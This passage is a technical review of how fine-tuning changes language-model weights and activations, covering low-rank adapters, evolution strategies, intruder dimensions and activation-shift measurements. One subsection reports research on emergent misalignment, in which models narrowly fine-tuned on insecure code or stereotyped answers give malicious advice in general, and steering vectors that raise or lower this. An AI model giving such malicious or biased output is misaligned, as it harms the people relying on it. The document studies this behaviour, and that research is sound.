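An update made of thirteen 16-bit numbers holds 208 bits, about enough to store ten random six-digit numbers. That is far too little to teach a model arithmetic or a list of new facts, so the update must mostly change how the model uses abilities it already has.

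Some of the gain may only reflect answer format. In a second set of results in the same paper, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and training 13 numbers raised this only to 91.8%. The average over six maths benchmarks, most of them harder, is more informative. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

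Larger Qwen models needed fewer trainable parameters, but Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Their results cover only mathematics.

### Many solutions close by

If a few random directions are enough, good solutions should be common around the pretrained weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how common they are by adding Gaussian noise to every weight and checking whether the model improved. They define the density of solutions as

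δ(m) = probability that score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m

where ε is the noise and m is the required improvement. In Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with size.

Gan and Isola then turned this into a training method that tries thousands of random changes, keeps the best 50 and takes a vote among the resulting models' answers. With equal training compute, it mostly matched or beat GRPO and PPO, two reinforcement learning methods. But the vote gave it an advantage, because the models trained with GRPO and PPO answered each question only once. Gan and Isola also found that part of the improvement came from better formatting.

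In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that the reward curves sharply along a few "stiff" directions and is nearly flat along the rest. Their evidence comes from evolution strategies, which add random noise to many copies of the model, score each copy, and move the weights towards the noise that scored well. About 30 copies per step are enough to fine-tune models with billions of weights. We would expect the method to need far more if it had to estimate the slope in every direction.

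Their hypothesis also explains why training reward often rises, peaks and then falls. Near the best weights, moving a distance x away from them along a direction of curvature λ lowers reward by ½λx². Each training step pulls x back toward zero at a rate proportional to λ, while noise moves it randomly. With small steps, these effects balance at the same average loss of reward for every direction, but flatter directions take longer to reach that balance.

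In Liang and colleagues' example, 16 stiff directions have a curvature of 1 and 112 flat ones have a curvature of 0.05. The stiff directions settle first, which produces the early improvement. The flat directions take 20 times as long to settle, and their combined loss ends up 7 times as high because there are 7 times as many of them. The researchers did not measure the full curvature of a language model's reward, so the evidence that it has only a few stiff directions is indirect.

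Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, show that how many trainable numbers are needed depends on the direction from the starting weights to the solution as well as on curvature. Suppose the solution is 1 unit away and a loss of 0.01 is acceptable. If the solution lies along a direction of curvature 0.01, the starting loss is 0.005 and no training is needed. Along a direction of curvature 100, the starting loss would be 50, so training is needed. Pretraining could therefore lower the fine-tuning dimension by leaving the weights wrong mainly in low-curvature directions, where errors add little to the loss.

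### The unrestricted path

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, measured how a model's weights change when training can adjust all of them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in sequence, once with GRPO and once with evolution strategies. The table gives the total change from the original weights after the first and last tasks. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares, and it never exceeds the ordinary rank.

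| | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the change, first task | 1.00 | 87.28 |
| Length of the change, all four tasks | 1.84 | 173.00 |
| Average stable rank, first task | 60 | 1,100 |
| Average stable rank, all four tasks | 103 | 1,078 |

Both methods reached about 75% accuracy when used to train the model on only the first task, an arithmetic puzzle. But their changes to the weights were nearly perpendicular, and evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far as the other method did.

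Almost all of that distance is a random walk. If every step were pure noise, the expected squared distance after T steps would be

α² D T / N

where α is the step size, D the number of weights and N the number of noisy copies per step. With α = 0.00075, about 4 billion weights, 30 copies and 100 steps, the distance comes to about 87. After 400 steps it is 173. Both figures match the measurements. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) puts the waste at about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for each unit of useful movement.

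The two methods' solutions were still connected, in that Hoy and colleagues found no drop in accuracy when they averaged the two sets of weights in different proportions. This fits a large, nearly flat set of solutions, in which only a few directions matter for the task and training can move freely along the others. Movement along those other directions can still affect other abilities. Over the four tasks, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and ended at 78.3% with GRPO.

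GRPO's changes were much more concentrated, but their stable rank of 60 means their rank was at least 60. TinyLoRA's changes have a rank of at most 2 per matrix, so even gradient-based training may use more directions than it needs.

A plot of saved checkpoints can make such a path look lower-dimensional than it is. Suppose a researcher saves the weights throughout a long random walk in billions of dimensions and computes their principal components. The k-th component accounts for about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first accounts for 61% and the second for 15%. The path looks almost two-dimensional even though every step went in a new direction. A few dominant components are therefore weak evidence that training followed a low-dimensional path, unless they account for clearly more variance than those of a random walk.

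Training only a few parameters can still change activations along many dimensions. In TinyLoRA, changing one shared parameter alters many weight matrices at once, and the activations for different prompts can then move in thousands of different directions.

### Do tasks share the same directions?

Gan and Isola scored 500 random changes on seven tasks, including maths, coding, story writing and chemistry. Changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt others, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. This is evidence against the idea that pretraining prepares one small set of directions for all later tasks, because changes that help one task should then often help others.

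Hoy and colleagues' results also suggest that new tasks use partly new directions, because the stable rank of GRPO's total change grew from 60 to 103 as tasks were added. Direct measurements of the overlap are scarce. In *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Steele (2026) trained LoRA adapters for an image model on successive groups of image categories. The smallest angle between the gradient subspaces of different groups was about 60°, so even the best-matched directions had a cosine of about 0.5. This is more overlap than unrelated directions would have in a large space, but far less than a shared subspace would have. Whether language tasks overlap to the same degree is unclear.

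### Where small updates fall short

LoRA can match full fine-tuning on a task while changing the weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. After full fine-tuning, the leading vectors closely matched the original ones. After LoRA, some leading vectors, which the paper calls intruder dimensions, had a low cosine similarity to every original vector.

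Confining a change to a few directions makes such intruders likely. A rank-1 change of length 20 has one singular value of 20. If a change of the same length is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, each singular value is 20/√4,096, or about 0.31. The concentrated change can outrank most of the original directions, while the spread-out one barely affects them. In Llama 2 7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but in the model trained on maths they had disappeared at rank 2,048.

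Intruder dimensions also harm the model. When Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank these dimensions' singular values after training, the model predicted pretraining text much better and lost little accuracy on the new task. Models trained with LoRA still usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones.

A low rank may be too small for harder tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues cite work by Dan Biderman and others in which LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning on code generation. Work by He and colleagues also describes a gap on complex tasks. The limit on small updates is firmer when a model must learn new knowledge, because an adapter cannot store more information than its numbers can hold. The 65,536 numbers in the rank-8 example hold about a million bits at 16 bits each, which may be plenty for a change of style but not for a large body of unfamiliar facts.

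The choice of which weights to train matters as well as the number. Some models have "super weights", single weights whose removal ruins the model's predictions. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tried training only these and other very large weights in OLMo 1B. Whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192, accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training with rank-8 LoRA on the attention matrices instead raised accuracy to about 67%.

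The paper attributes LoRA's success to coordinated changes across whole layers. But training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same MLP matrices also raised accuracy, to 64%. Sparse updates can work, then, and the collapse is specific to training the super weights and their neighbours. All the runs used the same learning rate, so a smaller one might have prevented the collapse.

### Has pretraining already built the features?

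Morris and colleagues suggest that their result arises because the model already contains the mathematical knowledge it needs, and fine-tuning only has to change the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer. More generally, pretraining may build the features that a task needs, so that fine-tuning only has to strengthen or combine them. The number of adjustable directions needed to fine-tune RoBERTa fell as its pretraining went on, which fits this idea.

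Gan and Isola tested the role of pretraining more directly with a small network that continues curves. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, random changes to its weights produced many plausible continuations of a straight line, some of them very accurate. Without pretraining, small random changes had almost no effect on the shape of its output. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so there was little room for improvement. In this toy setting, then, varied pretraining placed many different useful solutions near the pretrained weights.

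The form of the training examples also has a large effect on how many adjustable directions fine-tuning needs. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on the same maths problems with solutions written in different styles. For each style, they found the smallest LoRA that reached the same accuracy on the training problems.

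| Training solutions | LoRA parameters needed | Overall test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 million | 7% |
| Short reasoning | 3.9 million | 33% |
| Short reasoning with two irrelevant steps | 533 million | 26% |
| Reasoning written by a larger Gemma model | 2.1 million | 42% |

The first figure is larger than the model itself because full-rank LoRA trains two matrices in place of each original one. Across 14 styles, those with lower parameter counts tended to have higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The irrelevant steps are a useful control because they raised the count more than a hundredfold without changing the problems or answers.

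Good reasoning may need few parameters because each step is something the pretrained model can already do. How predictable the text was to the untrained model also correlated with accuracy (0.82). The answer-only figure of 5,246 million parameters may partly reflect the number needed to memorise answers, since a model that cannot work out an answer in one step can still reach high training accuracy by memorising it.

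A low dimension does not by itself show that the features already exist. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues trained a digit network from random weights, and it needed only 0.4% as many trainable numbers as it had weights. Low-rank updates also worked from random weights in Roger and colleagues' forecasting experiments, though they took longer.

Fine-tuning may also need directions that are not prominent in the pretrained model. In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) examined adapters in two models with 3 billion parameters. Training worked best when they kept only two or four of the directions each adapter had learned to write to. When they restricted a trained adapter to the leading principal components of the original model's activations, most of its benefit disappeared. The benefit therefore depended on directions outside those in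 which activations already varied most, although these directions could still be existing features with little variance. The study used only two random seeds and about 1,000 training examples per task.

The evidence supports a modest version of the idea for mathematics, where 208 bits can produce much of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The evidence is much weaker for tasks that require new knowledge. A direct test would measure one task's fine-tuning dimension twice with the same accuracy target, first from the pretrained weights and then after shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. Shuffling preserves the scale of the weights but destroys the learned features, so a large rise in the dimension would show how much those features contribute.

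## What path do activations take during fine-tuning?

On a fixed text, a model's activations move quickly at the start of fine-tuning and slowly after that. When the training data is narrow, part of the movement is the same on every text, even text unrelated to the training topic. It is harder to establish whether fine-tuning follows directions learned in pretraining or adds new ones, because several common measurements would give the same result either way.

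### Measuring the path

Let h(x, p, ℓ, t) be the activation at position p of text x, in layer ℓ, after t training steps. Researchers use "trajectory" for movement along ℓ, p or t. Changing ℓ follows one token through the layers, and changing p follows the activations from token to token as the model reads or writes. Changing t, with everything else fixed, shows how fine-tuning changes the activation. The text has to stay the same because a fine-tuned model writes different answers, which would produce different activations even in the same model.

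The usual method records the same N activations before and after training and subtracts:

Δ_i = h_i(after) − h_i(before)

The mean shift is the average of these differences Δ_i. Subtracting it from each difference and computing principal components shows how the remaining change varies from token to token.

Another measure is the overlap between the leading directions before and after training. If the columns of V_0 and V_t hold the top r directions at the start and at step t, then

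overlap = (sum of the squared entries of V_tᵀV_0) / r

The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random sets of 32 directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average overlap of 32/4,096, or 0.8%.

The table shows how these measures, computed from centred activations, respond to three simple changes.

| Change in the activations | Differences after centring | Overlap of leading directions | Effective rank | Nearest neighbours |
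|---|---|---|---|---|
| All move by the same vector | None | 1 | Same | Same |
| The whole set rotates into unused directions | Spread over many directions | 0 | Same | Same |
| Two groups move apart along the top direction | One direction | Near 1 | Falls | Some change |

Effective rank cannot detect a rotation into entirely new directions. Centring the differences removes any shift that all texts share, so their principal components cannot show it.

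### A small angle can hide a large change

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on one task each, updating every weight. Chopra compared each copy's activations with the starting model's on held-out examples of the task, then used a sparse autoencoder trained on the starting model to convert both sets of activations into feature strengths and compared those in the same way.

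| Training task | Activation cosine, layer 7 | Activation cosine, layer 22 | Feature cosine, layer 7 | Feature cosine, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Maths word problems | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 are 28% of their length apart, so a cosine this high can still reflect a sizable change.

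The change may be larger still relative to the part of the activation that carries information about the token. Suppose every activation has length 10 and includes the same offset of length 9.5. The part that differs between tokens then has length about 3.1. If training doesn't change the offset but rotates this smaller part until its cosine with its old direction is 0.59, the whole vector still has a cosine of 0.96 with its old direction. The feature cosine of 0.557 is close to 0.59, so a shared offset could explain much of the gap between the two measures. Computing the activation cosine after subtracting the mean would test this.

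The autoencoder can also exaggerate change. It sets any feature whose strength is below a threshold to zero, so a slight change in the activations can switch a feature on or off. It may also describe the fine-tuned activations less accurately than the ones it was trained on.

After centring, the first principal component of the differences explained 68% to 89% of their variance at layer 7, but 17% to 33% at layer 22. Chopra concludes that early layers undergo a broad, low-dimensional shift and that later ones change in more varied ways. The sample included all token positions, so a few unusual tokens could also produce the early concentration. If one token in 100 has a massive activation of length 1,000 that changes by 1%, while the other 99 have length 10 and change by 9%, that token accounts for over half of the squared change. Repeating the analysis without first tokens would show how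 much of the concentration remains.

### The same shift on unrelated text

The mean shift that centring removes can be informative by itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven starting models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most were trained on narrow data, such as risky financial advice or documents containing false facts about baking cakes.

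The researchers ran each model and its starting version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the differences in the middle layer, and then interpreted the resulting vectors in two ways:

- They inserted the vector into a prompt that makes a model repeat words, and recorded the tokens it predicted. For the cake model these included "Culinary", and for the financial model "stocks" and "investments".
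- They added a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When they asked the cake model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced something like a baking manual.

One model had learned to like cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers. Its vectors still produced "cat" and "kitty".

To check that they were not reading too much into such words, the researchers gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better on specific details.

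The gradient of a weight matrix, Σ δxᵀ, suggests why narrow training affects unrelated text. If all the input activations x share an offset m, the sum splits into two parts:

Σ δxᵀ = (Σ δ) mᵀ + Σ δ(x − m)ᵀ

When every training example needs a similar correction, the error signals δ add up and the first part is large. A step along this part changes the matrix's output for any input that contains m, whatever the text is about. When the corrections vary, the error signals partly cancel.

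Consistent with this, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data mostly removed the trace. The researchers suspect the trace is a form of overfitting. Removing the shift from the activations made the fine-tuned models worse on their training data and better on unrelated data, so the models use it. The result may not extend to broad training, such as turning a base model into a general assistant, where the examples have much less in common.

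### Directions for misaligned behaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training on harmful examples can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, models fine-tuned only to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on other subjects. Gulati and Raval (2026) write in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* that earlier studies, including one by Anna Soligo and colleagues, traced emergent misalignment to directions in activation space that harmful responses share, whatever the question is about.

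Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces, then asked it about unrelated images. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100, counting the worst of three answers to each question. Fine-tuning with rank-128 LoRA raised the average score from about 1 to 71. Ten principal components accounted for 60% to 70% of the variance in the fine-tuned model's activations, and the researchers conclude that the misaligned behaviour occupies a low-dimensional subspace.

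That figure does not support the conclusion, because it describes the fine-tuned model's activations as a whole, not how they differ from the starting model's. Ordinary activations can be even more concentrated, as they are in the middle of Qwen3-0.6B before scaling. The concentration was also similar at every LoRA rank from 8 to 256, although the misalignment score rose from 39 to 71 over that range. Running the same calculation on the starting model would show how much of the concentration is related to misalignment.

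Their steering experiment is better evidence. They averaged the differences between the two models' activations over a set of prompts, then added or subtracted multiples of this vector while the fine-tuned model was answering. At layer 20, subtracting 1.7 times the vector lowered the score from 71 to 50, and adding 0.5 times the vector raised it to 79, so a single direction accounts for part of the behaviour. Much of the misalignment probably lies outside that direction, because further fine-tuning on harmless examples from an unrelated subject lowered the score more, to 41.

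### Fast at first, then slow

On the three tasks that Chopra measured at several checkpoints, layer 22 activations had already reached 85% to 89% of their final distance from their starting points after 400 of the 2,000 training examples. A random walk would have covered about 45% of its final distance by then. The features kept changing, however. On the logical inference task, the feature cosine fell from 0.740 after 400 examples to 0.557 by the end.

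Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) found a similar early burst with a different method in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on conversations chosen to teach helpfulness, harmlessness or both. At each checkpoint, they recorded the last-token activations for the same 750 prompts.

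Persistent homology describes the shape of such a set at every scale. It links any two points that are closer than some distance, and gradually increases that distance from zero. Points merge into groups, and loops appear and later fill in. The method records the distances at which each group or loop appears and disappears. Comparing these records between successive checkpoints shows how fast the shape changes.

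The speed rose, peaked and fell early in training. In Gemma 3 1B, it peaked near step 20 in every repetition. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal, more of the change in loops came in the first third of training than expected if the checkpoints were in random order.

The changes for the three training goals were also similar, with median cosines of 0.79 to 0.94 between them. These cosines compare lists of 41 numbers that summarise the shape, so they can be high even when the activations moved in different directions. For example, if one goal pulled two groups apart along one axis and another goal pulled them apart along a perpendicular axis, the summaries would be identical.

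One of the 41 numbers measures how evenly spread the merging distances are. It fell in the three models that Malhotra and colleagues treat as base models and rose in Phi-3, which had already been instruction-tuned. The researchers attribute this difference to the models' starting points, but Phi-3 was the only instruction-tuned model in the comparison, so something else about it could equally be the cause.

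### Supervised, preference and reinforcement training

The training method may affect whether activations spread out or become more concentrated. Li and colleagues measured the effective rank of Tülu 3.1 8B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 8B in three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers raised the effective rank.
2. Direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, raised it further.
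3. Reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check lowered it.

They point out that the second-stage loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example. Contrastive training teaches a network to tell matching items from non-matching ones, and it raises effective rank in vision models.

They also tested how reinforcement learning affects the variety of a model's answers, using AMC-23, a set of competition maths problems. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems than its starting version when both had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had 256.

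We would expect such a reversal if training makes answers less varied. A model with a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt would solve about 28% of problems within 16 attempts and 99% within 256. A second model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest would score 50% both times, putting it ahead of the first at 16 attempts and far behind at 256.

Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions, but their evidence is also correlational. A model's outputs can also become less varied without any change in effective rank. For example, multiplying the output matrix by a constant greater than 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely without changing the activations.

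The three stages also differ in their data, and each began where the last one ended, so comparing them within one pipeline cannot isolate the effect of the training method. Supervised training does not always raise the effective rank. When Roger and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on time series, its effective rank on ordinary text fell sharply. A fairer comparison would train the same starting model with each method, on the same problems and for the same number of steps.

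In another experiment, Li and colleagues took OLMo 2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining and ran supervised fine-tuning on the same set of conversations. Later checkpoints had a higher effective rank. After fine-tuning, they predicted similar conversations better than earlier checkpoints did, but predicted a different set of instructions worse. Li and colleagues link the higher rank to greater sensitivity to the fine-tuning data, but longer pretraining also changes much else in a model.

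### Examples in the prompt or changes to the weights

A model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called few-shot prompting. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared it with LoRA fine-tuning on 9,181 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They grouped the last-token activations into clusters. To see what the members of each cluster had in common, they scored how well the clusters matched a set of labels, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match.

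With five examples in the prompt, the early layers of Llama 3 8B grouped questions by subject with a score of 0.82, compared with less than 0.27 without examples. Fine-tuning had little effect on this grouping. It mainly changed the later layers, which grouped questions by the model's answer (A, B, C or D) with a score of about 0.25. With few-shot prompting, that score stayed below 0.05, although accuracy was similar to that of fine-tuning. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the later layers were more similar under the two methods.

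The grouping by subject may partly reflect repeated text. The pool of examples contained only five questions per subject, so if each prompt used examples from the same subject as its question, all five-shot prompts on one subject contained the same five examples. These prompts would then produce similar activations even if the model did not represent the subject.

Fine-tuning raised the peak intrinsic dimension in the middle of Llama 3 8B from 14 to 21, compared with 16.5 when the prompt contained five examples. The estimate fell steeply over the next three layers in all three cases, so the fall is not specific to fine-tuning.

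Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, found lower estimates of intrinsic dimension for fine-tuned models than for few-shot prompting, the opposite of what Doimo and colleagues found. They used four models, including Llama 3 8B, and eight datasets, including the same multiple-choice test. They acknowledge the conflict, which differences in method could explain. They used the TwoNN estimator, while Doimo and colleagues used Gride at a larger scale. Janapati and Ji also drew their examples at random for each prompt, which makes the prompts more varied and could raise the few-shot estimate.

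Janapati and Ji also tracked the estimate through 15 passes over the training data. It sometimes fell at first, then generally rose, and it changed most in the later layers. Some large improvements in accuracy came while the estimate was falling, so it was not a reliable guide to accuracy.

The later layers also changed most in the study by Doimo and colleagues. They measured the share of an activation's nearest neighbours that stayed the same after fine-tuning. In Llama 3 8B, this share fell from about 50% to 30% between layers 13 and 17. They therefore suggest giving LoRA a higher rank in later layers. However, the residual stream carries every early change forward, so differences build up with depth even if training alters all layers equally. Replacing the starting weights with the fine-tuned ones a few layers at a time and measuring accuracy would show which layers matter.

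Half of the neighbours in the earlier layers had also changed, even though the cosines were near 1. When the intrinsic dimension is around 20, many neighbours are almost equally far away, so small movements are enough to change their order.

### Old directions or new ones?

Fine-tuning might work within structure that pretraining has already built, strengthening some directions and weakening others. The stability of the leading directions supports this. *ZO-Act* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B to judge whether one sentence implies another, then compared the leading directions of the inputs to the query matrices in three layers before and after training. The overlap was close to 100% for the top direction and slightly lower for the top 32, far above the 0.8% expected by chance.

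The leading directions would stay the same even if fine-tuning added a new direction with little variance. The researchers also did not centre the activations, so the top direction may mostly be their shared offset from zero.

Their training method gives more direct evidence. It lets each weight matrix's update respond only to the input's component along r leading directions, which stay fixed during training. With r = 1, the model reached 87.0% accuracy on the same task, compared with 92.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Although the update then responds to only one existing direction, its output can point in any direction, including a new one. If the input's component along that existing direction is nearly the same for every token, the update adds nearly the same vector each time, much like the shift that narrow fine-tuning leaves on unrelated text.

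Models can also use activations that ordinary text does not produce. Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024), in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, froze Llama 3.2 1B and trained 20 artificial token vectors placed before each question. Some of the vectors that started far from the model's usual activations stayed there. The model answered as well with vectors that started far away as with those that started elsewhere, although training took longer. When the researchers also trained vectors inserted into the last three layers, some sets ended up entirely outside the usual activations.

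This shows that new regions are usable, but not that fine-tuning uses new directions. The weights never changed, so the experiment doesn't show where ordinary fine-tuning takes activations. The evidence also comes from two-dimensional plots of principal components, where a distant point may lie far along a familiar direction. Some of the distance may not matter to the model, because Llama normalises the input to each block, which removes differences in vector length.

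Another objection to the idea of a carefully carved path is that training disturbs unrelated features. Chopra moved the starting model's activations along the main directions of change and recorded which features switched on or off. At layer 22, code-related features were the largest group after training on logical inference (4 of 10 features) and on maths (5 of 20), although neither task involves code. These counts are small and hard to interpret without a baseline, since code features may be just as common in the autoencoder's whole dictionary. Even a real disturbance would not require new directions, because the affected features already existed.

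Chopra concluded from the same analysis that safety training acts unusually early in the network, citing 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method selects ten features for each direction it flags as unusual, so these counts reflect only three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

A stricter test needs a definition of a new direction. Take the k directions that hold 99% of the variance in the starting model's activations on a broad sample of text, and let P be the projection onto them. The share of the change that stays within existing structure is

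share = Σ |PΔ_i|² / Σ |Δ_i|²

If k is 1,000 in a model with 4,096 coordinates, changes in random directions would give a share of about 24%. A share near 90% would mean that fine-tuning mostly reuses directions in which activations already varied, and one well below 24% would mean that it mostly avoids them.

A direction with a low share may not be new, because it might belong to a feature that rarely appears in the sample, such as an uncommon language. A direction is new in a strong sense only if no text moves the starting model's activations noticeably along it. To matter for the task, it must also affect behaviour, so that removing it from the fine-tuned model's activations removes some of what the model learned.

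The closest evidence comes from Sato and colleagues, who found that trained adapters lost most of their benefit when they could write only to the original model's leading principal components. Updates that respond to a single leading direction have also succeeded. Together, these results suggest that fine-tuning can take its input from dominant structure and still write to directions that were minor in the original model. The two results come from different models and tasks, so they need to be tested together.

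Persistent homology and neighbour counts cannot show what path activations take during fine-tuning, because these measures of shape depend only on the distances between activations, which stay the same if the whole set rotates into unused directions. Behaviour does not reveal the path either. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning can restore a behaviour without reversing an earlier change to the weights, but they could not tell whether the models had reused existing circuits or formed new ones.
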